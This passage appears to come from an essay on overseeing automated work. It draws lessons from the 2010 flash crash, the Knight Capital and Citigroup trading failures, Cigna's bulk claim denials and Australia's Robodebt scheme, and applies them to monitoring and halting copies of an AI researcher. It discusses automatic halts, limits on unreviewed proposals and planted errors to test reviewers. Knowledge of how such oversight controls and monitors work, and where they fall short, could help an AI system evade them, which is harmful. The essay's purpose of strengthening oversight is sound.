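Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders' part in the crash using records of every E-Mini trade, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour on the three preceding days, then compared changes in those accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship did not change significantly while the price was falling on 6 May, although it did change for the slower intermediaries. The high-frequency traders' share of volume was 29%, compared with the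 usual 34%.

Their programs therefore behaved much as they had on calmer days, but the market still crashed. The distributional-equivalence argument requires an imitator to match past behaviour in this way, but the same behaviour can have different effects when conditions change. Quickly reselling a few thousand contracts does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but on 6 May it added to the selling.

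Other researchers dispute the details. The data company Nanex argued that the large seller never placed orders that would trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite a study that found unusual trading patterns hours before the crash.

The five-second halt did not require anyone to determine what had caused the crash. Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities brought a case against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao, which reopened the question of whether manipulation had contributed. CME Group (2015) supported prosecuting manipulation and offered to review new information, but maintained that both its own analysis and the regulators' showed that the futures market had not caused the crash. That is a generous reading of the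 regulators' staff report, which traces the first liquidity crisis to E-Mini futures trading.

### From circuit breakers to price bands

The US already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500, and in September it extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds. These circuit breakers applied across all US markets, so orders couldn't move to another exchange during a halt.

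A circuit breaker of this kind acts only after the price has moved. The next system, called limit up-limit down, also blocks trades at prices outside a band. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe a band that was usually centered on the average price over the last five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds, it extended 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes. It was twice as wide for most other securities.

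| Safeguard | What triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini halt, as of May 2010 | Stop orders that would move the price more than 6 index points | 5 seconds |
| Single-share circuit breaker | A 10% price change within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Limit up-limit down | The best offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy at the top, for more than 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |

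The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, after share prices fell worldwide. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-Minis had dropped 5%, the most their own rules allowed, before the stock market opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Gerig and Murphy, both SEC economists, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had at least one halt.

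Among 926 ETFs examined in more detail, the quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume was seven times more likely to halt than the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that lost the most waiting orders was five times more likely to halt than the quarter that lost the fewest. As in 2010, more orders were arriving while the market could absorb fewer.

The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to halt than those that followed it least, which suggests that many halts reflected a fall in the whole market rather than a fault in a particular fund. But the SEC's chair observed that some exchange-traded products had sold for much less than their holdings were worth, as reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015). With so many funds halted, traders probably found it harder to value the rest.

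According to The Trade, the SEC's study found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the volatility worse. NYSE, the New York exchange, also thought the market's safeguards needed strengthening. It is hard to tell how much damage the halts prevented, because a halt stops the price movement that would have shown it. The halts did show that a rule designed for one runaway price can cause problems when hundreds of prices cross the threshold together.

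### Whether research has anything like a price

The exchange could stop the fall in 2010 without reading any of the orders, because its computers already had the price, which reflected everyone's buying and selling and moved within seconds of the trouble. Stopping trading for five seconds did little harm, and buyers, many of them presumably using computers, could return at once.

Some kinds of research failure can be detected quickly. Lean rejects an invalid proof as soon as it checks it. Anthropic's monitor blocks agents' actions within seconds, so a sudden rise in blocked actions could trigger a halt. But a plausible proposal based on a misconception would produce neither signal. Engineers may take days or much longer to revert a bad change to a program, and scientists have sometimes taken decades to give up a mistaken theory. This delay is a problem for any plan to halt research agents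 automatically.

Activity is quick to measure but can be a misleading signal, as trading volume was in the fund's program. If copies of a researcher build on each other's papers, the number of follow-up papers will rise whether or not the first paper was right. An institution that released more work whenever that number rose would create a loop much like the one on 6 May.

An error rate measured by human reviewers would be more meaningful but slow to reveal a change. In the earlier example, copies of a researcher release 10,000 proposals a week, of which 2% are bad, and reviewers can check ten a week. If the reviewers choose those ten at random and catch 80% of the bad ones, they will find about four bad proposals in six months. If the error rate doubles, they will find about eight, but they would find eight or more about 6% of the time even if the rate had not changed. By then the copies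 would have released about 260,000 proposals.

A false alarm usually does less harm in research than in a market, since most proposals can wait a week. The institution could therefore halt everything whenever reviewers found a single bad proposal. At the original error rate, they would find the first one after about six weeks on average, and by then the copies would have released more than 60,000 proposals.

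## Knight Capital, Citigroup and limits on orders before they are sent

A trading halt acts only after orders have reached the market. Brokers can also check each order automatically before they send it. A research institution could copy these checks more easily than a trading halt, because they don't depend on a price that moves within seconds. Two expensive failures show what such checks can stop. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent millions of unintended orders. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares filled in the wrong box and entered an order for $444 billion. Neither case involved an imitation of a person.

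### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took customers' orders and divided each into smaller orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the system failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had told Power Peg to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested.
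2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the on-off setting that had once activated it.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one server.
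5. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

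The trades covered 397 million shares, so the average trade was only about 100 shares. Anyone who examined a single order would probably have found nothing odd.

### Why nobody stopped it in time

Knight's best chance to catch the mistake came before the market opened. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, but the SMARS team had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code.

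The faulty installation also triggered 97 automatic internal emails to a group of staff, starting at 8:01 a.m. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to act. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their screen did not display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions had come from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and if the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit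 in less than a second.

The technology team then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS before looking for the fault would have cost Knight much less and, like the five-second halt in 2010, would not have required a diagnosis.

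### What brokers must check automatically

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject several kinds of order before they leave:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital threshold set in advance;
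- orders outside suitable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders that break legal requirements, or that come from people without authorisation.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks. It may use an exchange's software for these checks if it keeps that control. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that only the broker, not the customer, may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day.

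The guidance also allows manual checks when a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

The rule does not give a dollar figure for the thresholds. Brokers choose their own, but they should be able to show why they chose a figure and how they keep it up to date. Suppose Knight had set SMARS to stop once unwanted positions reached $100 million. If positions had grown at a steady pace, SMARS would have stopped after about 41 seconds, even if nobody knew that a server had the wrong code. If losses had stayed in the same proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

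The rule also requires chief executives to certify every year that their firm's controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. Knight's compliance staff had confirmed that existing controls worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

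The European Union has similar requirements under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds price collars, which automatically block orders outside a set price range, and limits on the value of an order, its volume and the number of messages a firm may send. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and somebody still has to decide to use it.

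### A basket worth $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares, meaning a group of shares traded together, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain.)

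The trader did check the size of the order, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 for each unit. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest came from soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading to the end. The table shows the main limits on the basket.

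| Limit | Level | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one stock | $2 billion | No | With the limit below, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | No | See above |
| Value of the order for one stock | $50 million | Yes | Trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of a stock's average daily trading | 30% | Yes | Trader overrode it |
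| Total value of the basket | $100 million | Yes | Warning gave no figure because data were missing; trader overrode it |
| Total value of the basket | $4 billion | No | In force in New York but not in London |

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value, and the warnings stopped none of it. In 2013, Citigroup had introduced a limit for the equivalent New York desk that would have stopped the whole basket, but it never extended that limit to London.

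The remaining $196 billion went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which rejected $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets. It began to sell the rest, but its own automatic controls suspended another $163 billion of orders. By the time the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10, the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

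The losses would probably have been much larger if the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once. Instead, it was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, at about $100 million a minute. The trader had chosen that schedule for an order of $58 million, but it also limited how fast the algorithm could sell the mistaken order.

Citigroup's monitoring staff did not help in that time. The trader found the mistake alone, after noticing a strange figure on a risk screen. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. Within six seconds that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff did not pass them on, and at first phoned other trading desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. Software for a second monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended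 orders (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice*, 2024). That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The two regulators fined Citigroup more than £61 million in total. The case was the first that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, had brought under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024). 11KBW is the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority.

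### Why the warnings did so little

Both regulators criticised the pop-up's design, and a list of 711 messages is a poor way to warn anyone. But the trader then clicked "OK" on a much clearer message, a final confirmation window that gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Making traders scroll through every warning might therefore have achieved little.

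This incident involved one trader on one morning, but Citigroup already had evidence that its warnings were weak. After a smaller incident in 2020, another trader explained that problems with market data and price limits often triggered the pop-up on the desk. Traders who keep seeing a warning for minor reasons can reasonably expect the next one to be minor too. That year, internal auditors also found that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks.

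A hard block works as fast as the order is sent and doesn't need anyone to review it. But it also stops valid orders that are unusual, so firms tend to set the limit high. Citigroup's $2 billion limit for each stock was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to enter. The FCA found this limit too high to be effective, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident.

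Warnings make more sense for orders that are unusual but may be right, if somebody has time to check them. A firm could also require a second person to approve any override. That would work for a few unusual orders a day, but a reviewer who received hundreds at once would have the same difficulty as the trader.

### Limits that people loosened or switched off

Someone also has to keep the limits up to date. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended orders for a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. The change was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

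In another system, traders changed a limit on the value of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but they show why the American rule specifies who must control the checks.

A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology team switched off a check that repeated one made elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. In May the system began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share, much as Knight's had. The exchange noticed first, and by the time Citigroup's staff stopped the system, it had sent more than a million orders. Citigroup's monitoring team had received no alert because alerts depended on the disabled control. Sending deliberately faulty test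 orders through all the connected systems might have exposed the gap, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup tested its systems only one at a time.

### An ordinary order can still be wrong

Automatic limits work well on quantities that a computer can count. A maximum order size would have stopped Citigroup's basket, but not Knight's orders of about 100 shares. Stopping those would have required a check for duplicates, a cap on the number of orders or a limit on total exposure.

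None of these limits can identify a bad decision of ordinary size. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise to produce its price quotes. A limit on total exposure might have reduced the loss, but it could not have detected that the data were wrong.

Limits on individual orders can also cause trouble when people work around them. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part, which was within the limit, reached the closing auction. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back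 the next morning.

Even Citigroup's stricter limits allow large mistakes. A basket ten times too big, at $580 million, would be well below the $4 billion block now in place in London. Its average order would be less than $2 million, also far below the new hard limit for one stock. The trader would probably see a warning, but could override it.

Proposals from copies of a researcher would resemble Knight's orders more than Citigroup's basket. Each would look like the researcher's usual work, so a limit on the size of a proposal would stop none of them. A limit on total exposure would be more useful. Suppose an institution allowed no more than 100 unreviewed proposals to be in effect at once. If 2% of proposals are bad, two of those 100 would be bad on average, however fast the copies worked. But once the institution reached the limit, it could release new proposals only as reviewers cleared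 old ones, at ten a week in the earlier example. The reviewers would still have to find the two bad ones.

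## Bulk sign-off of insurance denials at Cigna

A limit on unreviewed work helps only if reviewers examine what reaches them. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, doctors reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of denials without reading the patients' files. Cigna's software compared codes with a list and did not imitate a doctor, so the case is evidence about the people who sign and not about how good an imitator would be.

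### Fifty claims in ten seconds

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a four-step system that Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

1. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure.
3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
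4. If it isn't, the software queues the claim for denial as not medically necessary. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial.

Former employees said medical directors signed denials in batches without opening any files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to internal documents. The average came from spreadsheets in which Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked, but ProPublica did not explain how Cigna had measured the time, and Cigna disputes the figure. The number of denials by individual doctors offers a way to check the speed of review without relying on that average.

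| Medical director | Denials in two months | Hours of work at 1.2 seconds each | Time per denial if the doctor did nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest of the three | 121,000 | 40 | 10 seconds |
| Second | more than 80,000 | 27 | 15 seconds at most |
| Third | more than 63,000 | 21 | 19 seconds at most |

The last column assumes a 40-hour week spent entirely on PxDx. Even then, the busiest doctor had less time per claim than the 14.4 seconds per proposal in the earlier example.

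ProPublica's web page had a counter that estimated how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied during the reader's visit. The counter seems to have inverted the average of 1.2 seconds per claim. In a copy of the page filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), it had reached 6,618 claims after 91 minutes and 55 seconds, or 1.2 claims per second.

Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that denying a claim in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill. This expense had unintentionally protected patients from doubtful small denials, until PxDx made such denials cheap. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to PxDx a nerve test that it had been covering without review. It added the test, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135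 per denial.

### Why Cigna says its process was sound

Cigna replied that the reporters had mischaracterised a simple sorting process that helped it pay doctors faster. It used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, which it covers only for particular diagnoses. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, for example. Cigna paid 94% of the claims automatically, and PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

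If the 94% also held in early 2022, the software sorted about five million claims in those two months, and doctors signed off on only the roughly 300,000 rejections.

Cigna also said that the check came after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from getting care, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a denied claim. It said that the savings went to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. It compared PxDx to a process at Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system automatically rejects claims for coding errors but not on medical grounds. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that PxDx is an algorithm. Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in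 the ordinary computing sense, though the label does not affect the quality of the doctors' review.

Cigna argues that a light review was enough because its published coverage policies already reflected clinical judgement and the services were too simple to need approval in advance. Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for both sides, Cigna maintains that medical directors did consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

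There is a reasonable argument for checking the rule thoroughly instead of reviewing every claim. Specialists could examine 50 lists of diagnoses far more carefully than anyone could review 300,000 denials, and it makes little sense to spend hundreds of dollars reviewing a $100 bill. But a list cannot account for a doctor entering the wrong code or for patient circumstances its writers did not foresee.

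Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* calls him a poor example, though its commentator has little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay.

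### Lawsuits and new laws

Patients sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to the complaint, the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors were using the system. The court disagreed, saying that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

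The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he took the patients' account of PxDx as true. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans' terms. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna also produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a PxDx denial, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence in reply.

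The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), an August request for more time, names only two plaintiffs. In *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, Hoff (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

California already required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make decisions about denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, also bars AI tools and algorithms from making these denials. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to exercise independent judgement on them. Neither law sets a minimum time per claim, so an insurer could still have every denial signed with little review.

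### Sworn statements at one a minute

American courts had dealt with mass signing before. In many states, a lender seeking to foreclose on a home had to file an affidavit in which an employee swore to the details of the debt from personal knowledge. In a December 2009 deposition, a GMAC Mortgage employee testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. When the practice became widely known in 2010, the press called it robo-signing, and several large lenders suspended foreclosures.

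In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion, in an agreement that also covered other abuses. Many of the borrowers had fallen behind, so many of the affidavits were probably right about the debt, even though they were false about what the signer knew.

### Why a conscientious person might sign

At both companies somebody had to sign, but the signer did not control how much work arrived. The length of Cigna's queue depended on how many doctors billed for the 50 procedures and on which diagnoses Cigna accepted. A medical director who worked more carefully would only have fallen behind, and Cigna sent each director a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

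A doctor could agree with the software in one click, but to disagree, the doctor had to find a reason, usually in the patient's file. If the average time per denial is right, the busiest doctor spent about 40 hours signing 121,000 denials. If opening and reading a file takes five minutes, doing so for just 1% of those denials would have taken another 101 hours. The time saved is enough reason for such a doctor to leave the files closed, even without a bonus for denying claims.

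Doctors also hear about few of the wrong denials they sign. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed those at the same rate, 28,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials would have gone unchallenged. Van Terheyden's appeal went to a different doctor, so the doctor who signed the original denial might never have learned that it was wrong.

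### Too little time or too much trust

People also approve a machine's mistakes because they stop checking a machine that is usually right, which is the reason psychologists have mostly studied. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that such complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not cure it.

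In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people handled several flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch did not have this difficulty.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a computer aid for a similar task and had others work without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events.

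Radiologists make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones chose it 80% and 20% of the time. They could all see the images, so missing information can't explain the drop.

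Lack of time and excessive trust need different remedies. A lighter load should help rushed reviewers catch more mistakes, which is the reasoning behind legal caps on the number of cervical smears one person may read in a day. Reviewers who trust the machine too much may not use the extra time, and it may work better to have them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An institution could find out which problem it has by giving some reviewers a tenth of the usual load, hiding the machine's verdict from others, and comparing how many mistakes each group catches.

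Lack of time explains much of the bulk sign-off at Cigna, since nobody can read a medical file in ten seconds. But the doctors also lacked information. Two told ProPublica that claims in the queue did not include even basic facts about the patient. A doctor who sees only two codes and a policy can repeat the software's comparison, but even a suspicious doctor with more time would have to open the file to learn that the patient is an exception.

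With copies of a good researcher, excessive trust would probably be the harder problem to fix. If 98% of their proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is rarely wrong and gets little practice at recognising the unsound ones.

### Finding rubber-stamping in the records

Most review systems log when somebody opens an item and when they approve it. A reviewer who approves a document one second after opening it, when it takes two minutes to read, has not read it. Averages are less informative. A doctor who studied one claim in 50 for a minute and signed the others unread would also average about 1.2 seconds, and a reviewer who leaves a file open over lunch would appear thorough. The full spread of times is more useful, as is whether reviewers spend longer on difficult items. Even a very short time can be enough if the task is only to confirm that two codes don't match.

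The rate of disagreement is also easy to calculate. If 2% of items are bad and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 10,000 items should produce about 160 objections, so a reviewer who raises none is almost certainly not checking. But if only one item in 100,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of finding no bad items in 10,000, so a record of unbroken agreement could come from that reviewer or from one who isn't checking. Reviewers who know that someone is counting their objections can also raise a few at random.

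To interpret the rate, an institution needs to know how many items are bad. It can estimate this with a sampled audit, which fully checks a random share of the items. Appeals are a poor substitute because people choose whether to make them. ProPublica reports that the chair of a House of Representatives committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. About 16% of all the refusals were therefore overturned on appeal, but we can't tell how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong. These refusals were also not PxDx decisions, and some patients may have won by supplying new information.

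Planted errors, the test suggested earlier for code reviewers, work even when nearly all the real items are correct, as long as the institution removes the planted ones before they take effect. If a reviewer passes all 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is unlikely to be above 6%. The planted errors have to be rare and resemble real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An institution that plants many errors will therefore overestimate the share its reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

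A planted fault also has to be visible to the reviewer. If Cigna had planted wrong denials that could be detected only from the patient's file, even an attentive doctor working from the queue would have signed them all.

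## Robodebt and the removal of the human check

At Cigna a doctor still had to sign each denial, even if only as a formality. Australia's Department of Human Services removed the human check for most cases in a scheme known as Robodebt, in which software calculated welfare debts and sent out the demands. The department had used the same calculation for years, but only on a small scale and after an officer had looked for better evidence.

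The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its report in July 2023. Royal commissions are Australia's highest form of public inquiry. Unless another source is named, this account follows the report's overview, much of which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

### How officers investigated a mismatch

The department ran Centrelink, which pays income support. The amount a person receives depends on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office usually has only a record of what an employer paid them over a longer period, often a year. From 2004 the department compared its own records with the tax office's to look for people who had under-reported their earnings.

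*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. Staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of the mismatches, so they chose the highest-risk ones.

1. An officer checked the file and, if necessary, asked the recipient to explain the difference.
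2. If an overpayment still seemed possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or similar evidence.
3. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer.
4. The officer entered the actual earnings for each fortnight and worked out whether there was a debt.

Averaging means dividing a total equally among the fortnights it covers. Under the department's guidelines, an officer could use it only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual figures. According to the Royal Commission's overview, recipients had often agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

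### Making room for 866,857 reviews

In 2015 the department proposed to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, with expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. At 20,000 cases a year, its officers would have needed 43 years. The department could meet the target only by cutting the work done on each case, and it did so in two stages.

| | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | From September 2016 |
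|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 in total | About 20,000 letters a week |
| Who found the evidence | Officer, from the recipient and then the employer | Recipient | Recipient |
| What happened without evidence | Officer could average as a last resort | Officer averaged | Software averaged |
| Who calculated the debt | Officer | Officer | Software, in most cases |

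The department stopped asking employers for payroll records a year before it removed officers from the process. During that year, officers still did the calculations and could listen to anyone who telephoned. The later system was meant to avoid these calls, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

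The change from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week is a 52-fold increase, but the yearly figure is for investigations and the weekly figure is for letters. The department's plan for 2016–17 is a better match for the earlier figure. Glenn reports that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews that year, 39 times as many as before.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe money, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Yet the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and recipients had no legal power to make the others search their records.

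The department had good reason to expect that most people would not manage this. In its 2015 pilot, only 40% of recipients made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure, so the department would have had only that figure in about 80% of cases. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

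### How averaging creates a debt

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and lawfully claim benefits for the other half. They would correctly report no earnings while on benefits. But the employer would report only the A$26,000 total for the financial year, which was all the tax office required. Dividing that total evenly among 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when the person had no work.

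The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so the software would find an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The scheme would therefore bill a person who owes nothing for A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10% penalty that it often added automatically.

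Averaging also makes the person's earnings look too low in the months they worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because they received no benefits then. People who claim only when they are out of work will therefore always appear overpaid, unless the employer gives the exact dates of the job. An expert report to the Royal Commission, described in an Austaxpolicy article, singled out students as badly served by averaging because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

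Averaging can also make a debt too low. Under the same simplified rules, someone who is on benefits all year, earns A$600 every second fortnight and reports none of it owes A$3,250, but averaging gives A$2,600. When Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, the department replied that it had not modelled this.

### A fault at any volume

Averaging was legally flawed even when it was rarely used, because the Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. Officers who averaged with the recipient's agreement may sometimes have had such evidence, but those who averaged because nobody could find the payslips did not.

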